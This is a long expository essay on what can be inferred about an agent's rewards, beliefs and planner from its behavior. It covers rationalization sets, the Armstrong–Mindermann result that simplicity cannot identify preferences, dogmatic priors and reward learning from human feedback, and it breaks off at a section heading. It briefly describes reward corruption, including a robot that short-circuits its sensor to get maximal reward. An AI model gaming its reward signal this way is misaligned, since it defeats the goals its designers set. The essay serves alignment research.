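# What All Explanations of a Learned Policy's Behavior Have in Common

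## Policies, rationalizations and what it means for a property to be shared

Economists and computer scientists have long tried to work out what an agent believes and wants from what it does. Economists do this through revealed preference, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938. They derive the conditions that a person's choices must meet if the person is optimizing anything. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm estimates an expert's goal from the expert's behavior. In both fields, several combinations of beliefs and goals usually fit the same behavior, and observing more of that behavior does not narrow them down to one.

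A person who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mind getting wet only a little, or she may think rain is unlikely and mind getting wet a great deal. An observer who sees only the umbrella can't tell which explanation is right. But if the person weighs outcomes by their probabilities, the chance of rain multiplied by how much she minds getting wet is greater than how much she minds carrying the umbrella. The observer can conclude this because it is true under both explanations.

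Trained AI systems raise the same problem. Developers can record what a system does in many situations, but reading beliefs or goals out of its parameters is much harder. It is therefore useful to know which properties are the same in every explanation that fits the behavior.

### Agents and their environments

The usual mathematical model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it by six ingredients:

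- a finite set of states S, the situations the agent can be in;
- a finite set of actions A;
- transition probabilities τ, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action;
- a distribution μ₀ over starting states;
- a reward function R, which assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from state s, by action a, to state s′;
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

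For a warehouse robot, a state might be a position and a battery level, an action might be a move in some direction, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel that reaches its shelf. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, and the value of a policy is its average return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. There may be several optimal policies.

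In an MDP the agent always sees which state it is in, but most real agents see less. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* sets out a more general model, in which the agent alternates between taking an action and receiving an observation. The sequence of actions and observations so far is called a history. An environment is a function that takes a history and the next action and returns probabilities for the next observation. A policy takes a history and returns probabilities for the next action. The MDP vocabulary still applies because every such environment is an MDP whose states are the histories.

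A utility scores a whole outcome or history, rather than a single step as a reward does. The return is one example. Other utilities are harder to divide into scores for each step. For example, a utility that gives credit only for visiting every room exactly once scores the route as a whole.

Most agents also do not know which environment they are in. An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments it treats as possible, and its prior is the weight it gives each one before it observes anything. No agent can treat every environment as possible, as *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues from the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory. If the class leaves out the true environment, the agent's predictions may never become accurate. Suppose an agent assumes that it is watching independent flips of a biased coin, but the sequence is actually one head, two tails,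 four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that just came up, and then the next run is all the other side.

Different priors can also lead to the same behavior. Suppose that in one environment, a first move to the left leads to heaven (the best possible reward forever) and a first move to the right leads to hell, while in a second environment the outcomes are swapped. An agent that assigns probability 0.4 to the first environment and 0.6 to the second should go right. So should an agent that is certain it is in a single environment where a hidden weighted coin decides, with the same odds, which move leads to heaven. Exactly the same policies are optimal for both agents, even though their beliefs differ.

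The last ingredient is the planner, the rule that turns a reward or utility, together with any beliefs, into a policy. A rational planner returns a policy with the highest expected utility. A Boltzmann-rational planner, common in inverse reinforcement learning, only favors better actions, taking action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β·A\*(s, a)). Here A\*(s, a) is the long-run value of the action minus the value of the best action available, and β measures how reliably the planner chooses good actions. A planner can also choose badly, for example by always taking the worst action.

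### What a regret guarantee leaves open

Regret is how much less value a policy gets in an environment than the best policy for that environment. Learning theorists call a hypothesis class learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount rate, has regret that shrinks to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. (When γ is close to 1, the agent has plenty of time to explore before the rewards that matter have passed.) The heaven-and-hell pair is not learnable, because the first move is irrevocable and no policy chooses the right one in both environments.

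*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) suggests that an agent has learned a fact when its behavior is optimal given that fact. Because this definition refers only to behavior, a learner may satisfy it without showing which hypotheses it holds. One reason is a theorem that if a countable class of environments is learnable, then Bayes-optimal policies (the best policies on average under the prior) learn it for any prior that gives every environment in the class some positive probability. We therefore can't tell from an agent's low regret across the class which of those priors it has.

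The other reason is that low regret does not determine the policy. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent has two actions, and one always incurs a higher loss than the other. The hypothesis class contains only bandits, environments in which the probability of each observation depends only on the latest action. One policy takes the higher-loss action as long as the observations alternate perfectly, then switches permanently to the lower-loss action when the pattern breaks. In a bandit environment, perfect alternation almost never lasts. If the observations behave like fair coin flips, the policy takes the higher-loss action for two turns on average, a negligible part of a long lifetime. This policy therefore has low regret throughout the class, as does the sensible policy of always taking the lower-loss action. But in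 an environment where the observations always alternate, the first policy takes the higher-loss action forever.

These questions are especially pressing in infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Kosoy's research program, for agents whose hypothesis class does not contain the true environment. An infra-Bayesian belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected value over the set. (The set is closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members.) A hypothesis of this kind can specify one regularity, such as "every fourth observation is a zero", and leave everything else open. Regret is the gap between a policy's worst-case value and that of the best policy for the same hypothesis. The policy with the flaw about alternation can have low regret on a class of set-valued bandits, so the same problem arises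 here. An observer also has many more candidate beliefs to consider, because there are many more sets of distributions than single distributions.

A betting game from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how much can depend on the observer's assumptions. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega chooses one question and offers a bet on it. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong answer loses $1. A bettor who thinks Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict the bettor's answers and pick a question the bettor will get wrong whenever there is one. The bettor then loses three times in four, for an average loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, holds a set of probability distributions that covers every way Omega might choose. Every way of betting loses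 on average under some distribution in that set, so she refuses to bet.

Suppose an observer sees only the refusal and makes three assumptions: Ingrid cares only about the money, her beliefs do not depend on how she would bet, and she either maximizes expected value or reasons from the worst case over a set of distributions. Then no single distribution can explain her refusal, because one of the two answers to any question has a probability of at least one half, and betting on that answer gains at least 5 cents on average. Her belief must therefore be a set of distributions. But if the observer drops the first assumption, an ordinary distribution and a ten-cent distaste for gambling explain the refusal equally well. Without the second assumption, so does a conviction that Omega can read her mind.

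### Rationalization sets and invariants

The general definitions build this dependence in. Fix a class C of possible explanations, each a combination of a planner p, beliefs B and a utility U. A rationalization of a policy π is a member of C that yields exactly π. The rationalization set of π, relative to C, contains all of them:

C(π) = {(p, B, U) in C : p(B, U) = π}

An invariant is a property that takes the same value at every member of C(π).

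Enlarging the class can only remove invariants. If a class D contains C, then D(π) contains C(π), so any property constant on the larger set is also constant on the smaller one. The reverse often fails, as Ingrid's case shows. At the extreme, an unrestricted class contains, for every policy, a utility that rewards following that policy.

A small class has its own dangers. If it contains no rationalization of the policy, every property is vacuously an invariant, because there are no rationalizations in which it could differ. This case is at least easy to notice, and it proves that one of the observer's assumptions is wrong. It is worse if the class omits the true explanation but contains a few false ones that fit the policy. The observer will then find invariants that look plausible but may be false of the agent, because an invariant is only as reliable as the assumption that the class contains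 the true explanation.

For rewards, Skalse and colleagues turn the idea into a formal test. They treat a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward and returns whatever the observer gets to see, such as an optimal policy. Even with unlimited data, the observer learns f(R) and no more. Two rewards with the same f(R) look identical, so f divides the space of all reward functions into cells of indistinguishable rewards. This division is the invariance partition of f. Let g be the thing that the observer would like to know. Then data f settles property g exactly when, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

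f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In other words, every cell of f has to fit inside a single cell of g. The data determines anything that can be computed from it, and further computation never removes ambiguity. If a table of long-run action values is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is any policy derived from it.

The test also shows why ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who only wants a policy that is optimal for the true reward can use any reward with the same optimal policies. Ambiguity is therefore harmless for this purpose if all the rewards that fit the data share those policies.

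### Between known and unknown

Many properties vary across the rationalization set but cannot take every possible value. Econometricians have studied such cases since the late 1980s under the name partial identification. Charles Manski began this research program, and Skalse and colleagues cite it as a model for their own. Its central object is what Molinari calls the sharp identification region, the set of all values of a quantity that could have produced the observed data under the given assumptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines a quantity as partially identified if this region is smaller than the range of logically possible values but larger than a single point.

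As a simple case of missing data, suppose a system will face 100 situations, and an observer has seen it in 80 of them, where it took the safe action 72 times. Without assumptions about the other 20, the observer can conclude only that the overall rate of safe actions is between 72 percent, if the system acts unsafely in all of them, and 92 percent, if it acts safely in all of them. Assuming that the system acts safely in at least half of the unseen situations raises the lower bound to 82 percent. Assuming that the unseen situations are just like the seen ones gives a single answer, 90 percent, but the 80 observations can't be used to check that assumption. Econometricians call this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which states that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

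The same three possibilities apply to explanations of a policy. An invariant has the same value throughout the rationalization set. A bounded property varies across the set but stays within a known range. A free property can take any value it could have taken before the observer saw anything.

Scientists don't usually report a range. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, quotes the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1953 told scientists to choose one of the hypotheses that fit their evidence and admitted that the choice "must to some extent be arbitrary". Manski objects that Friedman never explained why they should choose one when they could report what the whole range of hypotheses predicts. The objection seems strong for an observer of an AI system, because a confident guess about the system's goals could be wrong in precisely the situations that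 nobody has tested.

### An example with four options

An agent chooses among four options, a, b, c and d. An observer sees it pick a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and d from {d, c}. Let the class consist of agents that have a strict ranking of the four options and always pick the highest-ranked option on offer. There are 24 such rankings. The first two choices put a above b and b above c, and the third allows d to go anywhere above c, so exactly three rankings fit:

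| Property | d a b c | a d b c | a b d c | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from {a, c} | a | a | a | invariant |
| Position of c | fourth | fourth | fourth | invariant |
| Position of d | first | second | third | bounded (never last) |
| Choice from all four | d | a | a | bounded (never b or c) |
| Choice from {a, d} | d | a | a | free |

In all three rankings, a beats b, b beats c, a beats c and d beats c. The observer never saw the agent choose between a and c, but can still predict that choice. The rankings disagree on whether a beats d and whether b beats d. Two of the three put a above d, but this is no reason to predict that the agent would choose a unless the three rankings are equally likely, and nothing in the agent's choices supports that assumption.

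In general, the observed choices and whatever follows from them by transitivity form a partial order, meaning a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared. A linear extension is a full ranking that keeps all of the partial order's comparisons. Every partial order is the intersection of its linear extensions, so the comparisons that all the extensions share are exactly those already in the partial order. If two options x and y are uncompared, adding "x above y" cannot cause a contradiction, because that would require y to be above x already, and one can then complete the ranking. The same argument works for "y above x", so some extensions put x above y and others put y above x. For choices between pairs, the observer's complete list of invariants is therefore the choices already seen and whatever follows from them by transitivity.

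However, the observer assumed transitivity in choosing the class and did not learn it from the data. If the class also includes agents with cyclic preferences, each of the three unobserved pairs can go either way, so eight patterns of preference fit and the observer can no longer make the prediction about a and c. If the class keeps rankings but allows ties, and the agent can pick either of two tied options, then an agent that is indifferent among all four options also fits. The four comparisons then hold only in a weaker form; for example, a is at least as good as c.

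The example also shows that the test of Skalse and colleagues is stricter than the definition of an invariant. The three questions put to the agent divide the 24 rankings into eight cells, two with one ranking each, four with three and two with five. In every ranking in the cell the observer found, a is above c. If the agent had picked c over b instead, a and c would both rank above b, and the observer could not tell which of the two ranked higher. The answers therefore determine the order of a and c for this agent, but not for every agent. Someone deciding which behavior to record has reason to use the stricter test, but someone who already has a policy needs only its invariants.

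## What is shared when nothing is assumed about the planner, and why simplicity does not help

Enlarging a class of explanations can remove invariants but cannot add them, so it makes sense to begin with the largest class. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who assumes nothing about how an agent turns its goals into actions. The agent acts in an MDP without a reward function. Rewards depend only on the state and the action and lie between −1 and 1, and a policy picks a single action in each state. Any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner, including one with biases, false beliefs or carelessness built in. A rationalization of a policy π is a pair (p, R), where p is a planner, R is a reward function and p(R) = π.

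The observer knows the transition probabilities and the agent's action in every state. Behavior can't reveal more than this, because the observer can already predict everything the agent will do.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p returns for at least one reward, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

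To prove the first part, let p_π be the planner with p_π(R) = π for every reward R. The second part only restates what it means for p to return π for at least one reward.

The proof is trivial, but it means the observer can't infer anything about the reward. If some rewards have a property, such as "working is better than resting", and others lack it, then the rationalization set contains both (p_π, R₁), where R₁ has the property, and (p_π, R₂), where R₂ lacks it. The property is therefore not an invariant. It isn't bounded either, because every reward function appears in the set. Every property of the reward is therefore free, except those that all rewards in the class share by definition, such as lying between −1 and 1.

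The observer learns little more about the planner. The planner must return π for at least one reward, which excludes a planner that always returns some other policy, but it could return any policy for a different reward. The observer also cannot tell how well the agent pursues its goal. The agent does as well as possible if the reward is 1 for following π and 0 for anything else, and as badly as possible if the reward is −1 for following π and 0 otherwise.

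The explanations share only the policy and whatever the observer can compute from it. Since the observer knows the environment, this includes how often the agent visits each state, the chance that it ever reaches a particular state, and how much it would earn under any given reward. Applying the test of Skalse and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. The data here is the policy p(R), so it determines exactly those properties of the planner-reward pair that are functions of the policy, and no non-trivial property of the reward alone is such a function.

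Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help when nothing is assumed about the planner, because one can define an indifferent planner for a whole collection of environments as easily as for one. More environments do help if the observer knows that the agent is rational. Optimal behavior in a rich enough collection then determines the reward up to adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, and these changes are harmless.

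Bayesian inference runs into the same problem. To update on a policy, a Bayesian needs the probability of that policy under each reward, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) · P(p)

Without a prior P(p) over planners, this quantity is undefined, and behavior isn't evidence about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

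### No policy is a safe bet

When an observer can't identify the reward, a theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well a single policy can do under all the possible rewards. The theorem concerns agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward. For example, a house robot gets the maximum signal by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the shower signal is false or whether the shower really is good and the signal for baking cakes is false.

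In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner plays the role of the corruption, because behavior is a signal of the reward that the planner may have distorted in any way. Write V_R(σ) for the value of policy σ under reward R, and Reg(σ, R) for its regret. For every policy σ,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ · max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R).

In other words, every policy has some reward under which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

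The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Let M be the highest value that any policy gets under R, and m the lowest. The regret of σ under R is M − V_R(σ). Under −R all values change sign, so the highest value is −m and the regret of σ is V_R(σ) − m. These two regrets sum to M − m for every σ, so at least one is at least half of M − m. Since M − m is the largest regret possible under R, choosing R to maximize it gives the theorem.

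Suppose values under R range from −10 to 10. A policy worth 4 under R has a regret of 6 if the reward is R and 14 if it is −R. A policy worth 0 has a regret of 10 either way, and no policy has a regret below 10 under both rewards. Imitating the agent is no safer than any other policy, since the agent may be bad at maximizing its reward.

In a review published by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer complained that this was the earlier theorem in a new setting and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on their result about simplicity. The advice seems right. It is hardly surprising that the observer learns nothing when the planner is unrestricted, but much less obvious that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help.

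### Five explanations of one robot

A small example shows which explanations cause the problem. A robot's battery is either low or full, and the robot can charge or work. Charging always leads to a full battery, and working always leads to a low one. The robot charges when the battery is low and works when it is full.

A sensible explanation is that the robot gets a reward of 1 for working on a full battery, 0.2 for working on a low one and nothing for charging, and that its planner maximizes total discounted reward with γ = 0.9. The robot's policy is then worth about 4.74 when the battery starts low. Working once on the low battery before returning to the policy is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.74, or about 4.46, so charging is better.

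Call this reward R and its planner p. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its negative. Here −p makes the total reward as low as possible. The greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores the future, so −p_g takes the action with the lowest. Finally, let R_π be the reward that gives 1 for doing what the policy π does and 0 for anything else. All five pairs in the table yield the robot's policy:

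| Pair | Low, charge | Low, work | Full, charge | Full, work | Best policy for this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | charge when low, work when full |
| (−p, −R) | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 | always charge |
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | charge when low, work when full |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | work when low, charge when full |

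Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. In (p_π, 0), the robot follows a fixed rule and the reward is always zero. In (p_g, R_π), the robot is rewarded simply for doing what it already does. In (−p_g, −R_π), it is penalized for everything it does, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest reward. The greedy planner paired with the sensible reward R does not produce the robot's behavior, because it would work on a low battery to get the reward of 0.2.

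If the observer knew that the truth was either (p, R) or (−p, −R), they would still know quite a lot about the reward. Changing the sign preserves which state-action pairs have equal reward, so charging would earn the same reward in both states. It also preserves the size of every difference, so the rewards for working on a full battery and for charging would differ by exactly 1, though the observer wouldn't know which was higher. The observer also couldn't tell whether the robot was any good at its job. Its policy is optimal under R, but under −R it is the worst possible policy, and from a full battery it earns about 5.26 less than charging forever.

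The zero-reward pair gives all four state-action pairs the same reward, so the observer can no longer conclude that any two of them differ. The sign change left one equality intact, between charging on a low battery and charging on a full one, but the greedy pair removes it because R_π gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. For each of the six ways to compare two state-action pairs, some of the five rewards make the two equal and others make them different.

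### Why the degenerate explanations are simple

Several of these explanations look contrived, and the standard scientific response is to prefer simple ones. Researchers usually get around "no free lunch" theorems the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K_L(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program in the language L that outputs the object x. A simplicity prior gives a pair (p, R) a weight of about 2^(−K_L(p, R)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

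Their argument starts from six basic operations, each of which takes little code:

- turn a planner p into the pair (p, 0);
- turn a reward R into the pair (p_g, R);
- apply a planner to its reward, which turns (p, R) into the policy p(R);
- turn a pair (p, R) into its negation (−p, −R);
- turn a policy π into the indifferent planner p_π;
- turn a policy π into the reward R_π.

Chaining these operations turns any rationalization (p, R) of π into a degenerate pair. Applying p to R gives π. Building p_π from π and attaching the zero reward then gives (p_π, 0), and building R_π from π and attaching the greedy planner gives (p_g, R_π). Negating the last pair gives (−p_g, −R_π).

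A language is c-reasonable if these three conversions and the negation of a pair each lengthen the shortest program by at most c bits. In an ordinary programming language, c should be fairly small. The greedy planner, for instance, is little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

**Proposition 7.** In a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest rationalization of π.

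To prove this, let (p, R) be the simplest rationalization. Converting it into a degenerate pair adds at most c bits. The degenerate pairs are also rationalizations, so none of them can be simpler than (p, R).

**Proposition 8.** In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits.

Negating a pair adds at most c bits to its length. Negating it again gives back the original, so the two lengths differ by at most c bits.

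A simplicity prior can therefore favor a pair over its negation by a factor of at most 2^c. Which of the two it favors depends on details of the language, such as whether "maximize comfort" or "minimize discomfort" is shorter to write.

The two propositions matter when a policy takes far more than c bits to describe, as a person's does. They matter little for the robot, which has only four possible policies, because two bits are enough to specify one and c would be larger than that.

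Simplicity doesn't bring back any invariants either. A simplicity prior gives the members of the rationalization set different weights but does not remove any of them. An observer could remove some by keeping only pairs below a certain complexity. However, if the limit is at least c bits above the complexity of the true pair, the remaining set still contains the negation of the true pair and all three degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner also fits any other reward, and the resulting pair is only slightly more complex than the reward itself, so raising the limit slightly lets in many more pairs. A tighter limit might exclude these pairs, but to set one the observer would have to know the complexity of the true pair to within a few bits.

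Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. For example, counting running time as well as program length doesn't penalize (p_π, 0), which runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slower, because it runs the policy once for each available action to compute R_π. But a planner that receives the reward as source code can recognize code of this form and run the policy just once.

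Requiring only the reward to be simple does not help either, because the zero reward is as simple as possible. Requiring only the planner to be simple does not help because the greedy planner is very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the two to be about equally complex also fails, because an agent could be indifferent in some states and greedy in others, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. These arguments are sketches, not general theorems. In an introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, the researcher Rohin Shah notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He finds it only suggestive about the regularization that machine learning uses to favor simple models.

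### Is the right explanation more complex?

Propositions 7 and 8 show that simplicity can't clearly separate the degenerate pairs from the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that simplicity favors the wrong pairs. Their Conjecture 9 is that any reasonable explanation of a human policy, meaning one that fits human judgments about what is rational, is well above the minimum complexity. They offer three arguments for it but no proof.

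The main argument is that a reasonable pair contains more information than a degenerate one. A planner and a reward together determine how far the person's behavior falls short of the best behavior in every situation. For the degenerate pairs, this shortfall is zero everywhere or the same at every step. For a reasonable pair, it is very detailed. For example, people will pay more or less for a product after thinking of an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong the effect is for every product and every person. Armstrong gives a short version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*: biases and preferences together contain more information than the complete policy, so the policy can't be enough to determine them.

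Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgments of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answers are rational in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey affects what people say they value. A reasonable pair therefore contains facts about the person judging as well as the person acting. Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behavior to preferences, without success.

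An earlier draft turned the conjecture into a formal assumption with a constant that seemed chosen to make the proof work. The conference reviewer called the assumption strong and unjustified, but found the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score.

Critics have objected that these arguments show only that a reasonable pair is complex. The conjecture holds only if the pair is more complex than the shortest program that produces the policy π, and a person's policy is also complex. Suppose the brain really does produce behavior by running a biased planner on a set of preferences. Then the shortest program for π might do the same, and the reasonable pair might be the simplest rationalization. The degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because each contains a program for π, and even the shortest such program would already contain the reasonable pair.

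The critics add that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. One could instead propose that the universe began empty and that a single law lists every event, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These explanations are at most slightly more complex than the simplest one, and physicists have not yet found a complete theory either.

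The critics have weakened the case for Conjecture 9. The conjecture is true only if no short program can recover a person's biases from the person's policy, and nobody has shown this. But the critics haven't shown that the reasonable pair is the simplest one either, and human minds may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward. Propositions 7 and 8 hold in any case. Even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, its lead over its negation and the degenerate pairs is at most c bits. Nobody has measured c, and its size matters because a lead of one bit would give odds of two to one in favor of the reasonable pair, while a lead of ten bits would give odds of about a thousand to one.

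### The choice of language, and a parallel for priors

The constant depends on the language. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a fixed amount, but this amount can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their conclusion is false in some languages. One could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Occam's razor would then find the right answer. But only someone who already knew the answer could design such a language, and it would not be c-reasonable for any small c, because negating the pair would take an enormous number of extra bits.

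Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that the choice of language matters just as much for an agent's beliefs. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected discounted reward under a universal prior, which gives every computable environment some positive weight. The weights come from the lengths of programs on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, so choosing a machine is like choosing a language. Changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant for an agent that only predicts, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for an agent that acts.

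The central construction is the dogmatic prior, which can be built for any computable policy π from any universal prior and a small number ε. Let ξ be the average of all environments under the universal prior, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The dogmatic prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so experience never changes their relative weights, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε).

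Rewards are between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale values to the same range. Deviating from π is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, following π is its only optimal action. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI follows π and earns an average of one third per bit, while guessing at random would earn one half.

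For every computable policy, AIXI with a suitable universal prior performs almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. If the agent has a finite lifetime, each policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior, and there is also a single universal prior under which all policies are optimal. Leike and Hutter construct this prior from a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so that nothing the agent does in its lifetime affects what it observes.

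The parallel with Theorem 1 is close but not exact. In Theorem 1, every reward fits every policy. Here the agent is an exact maximizer that receives its rewards from the environment, and for every policy over a finite lifetime some prior fits, though not necessarily every prior. An observer who assumes only that an agent maximizes expected reward under some universal prior therefore has not ruled out any behavior.

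If an agent like AIXI acts forever in a computable environment, its estimate of what its own policy will earn converges to the truth with probability 1, whichever universal prior it started with. Any two universal priors that explain the same policy therefore lead to the same estimate of that policy's value in the long run, though their estimates for anything the agent never tries may differ forever.

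Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. We could require that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator, but a dogmatic machine may meet this requirement. With ε at 1/1000, it needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of π, which may also be short. Leike and Hutter point out that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for does not exist.

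### Same predictions, different advice

If we can't use simplicity to choose between explanations that predict the same behavior, we might ask why we need to choose, since nobody needs to in physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever change the relative probability of this theory and Einstein's, but an engineer could use either one, so this doesn't matter in practice. The best answer to the critics' comparison with physics is that degenerate theories of the universe are mostly harmless as long as we only want to predict what will happen.

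An AI system might also use explanations of behavior to give people what they want, and then two explanations with identical predictions can lead to opposite actions. In the table's robot example, a helper that believed (−p, −R) would make the robot charge forever. A comment on Armstrong's post gives a human example. Most people who drink coffee every morning don't take heroin. One explanation is that they would rather not depend on coffee and drink it out of weakness. Another is that they would love heroin and avoid it by mistake. With suitable models of human error, both explanations predict the same behavior, but an assistant that acted on the second would do terrible harm.

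Better prediction therefore doesn't solve the problem. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational. He regards preferences as an interpretation people place on one another. A commenter named Veedrac disagrees. He thinks his preference for a happy life over one of agony is an objective fact, and that having many possible models of it no more makes it subjective than having many temperature scales makes heat subjective. Even if Veedrac is right, an observer who has only the policy would need further evidence or an assumption to learn this fact.

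### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which no one can deduce from observing behavior. People seem to make these assumptions all the time. They often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is making a mistake, even though Theorem 1 applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone.

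These assumptions may be hard to identify. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keeps pressing another button until the outsider presses the switch again. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. It might want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch might change what it wants. Even an observer who knows the agent's complete algorithm can't tell which explanation is right without an assumption about what counts as interference.

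In the discussion of this example, a commenter suggested that a few obvious constraints would be enough. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, he presumably did not want to be stabbed. That constraint excludes the fully negated reward and many others. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong reward is easy to exclude, but thought that so many simple wrong ones would remain that adding enough constraints would amount to writing the right reward by hand. The commenter replied that the constraints would at least make the share of harmful rewards much lower.

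Some recent work gets its assumptions from training data or from the way people learn. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a method that collects behavior on tasks with known rewards and learns a mapping directly from behavior to reward. The method depends on people making the same kinds of mistakes on new tasks as on the training tasks. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace the assumption that a person is already close to optimal with the weaker one that the person is learning. They consider learners whose regret becomes negligible over time and learners who converge to an optimal Boltzmann policy. For each kind, they either prove guarantees for methods of inferring the reward or prove that no guarantee is possible.

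A result about human feedback shows how a single assumption can restore an invariant. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two responses is better. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that a person chooses response i over response j as

ℓ = η + β · (v_i − v_j),

where v_i and v_j are the true values of the responses, β ≥ 0 measures how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the longer response. If η can be anything, every assignment of values fits the data, because one can always set η to ℓ − β · (v_i − v_j). With β at zero, the person ignores the values entirely, just as the indifferent planner ignores the reward. Xing points out that neither more comparisons of this kind nor a prior over rewards can remove the ambiguity on its own.

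Now suppose people have no default tendencies, so η is zero, but their attention may still vary from one pair to the next. If 73 percent of people choose response A over response B, the log-odds are about 1. The difference in value might be 0.1 with β at 10, or 10 with β at 0.1, so its size remains unknown. But β can't be negative, so A must be better than B in every explanation that fits.

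## What a policy fixes about rewards when the planner and the environment are known

An observer who knows how the agent plans can learn much more about its reward. Suppose the observer knows the planner, the transition probabilities, the discount rate and the agent's complete policy. Only the reward is unknown, so the rationalization set is a set of rewards. It is easiest to describe this set by listing the changes to a reward that leave the policy unchanged. A property of the reward is an invariant if none of these changes affects it.

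### Potential shaping

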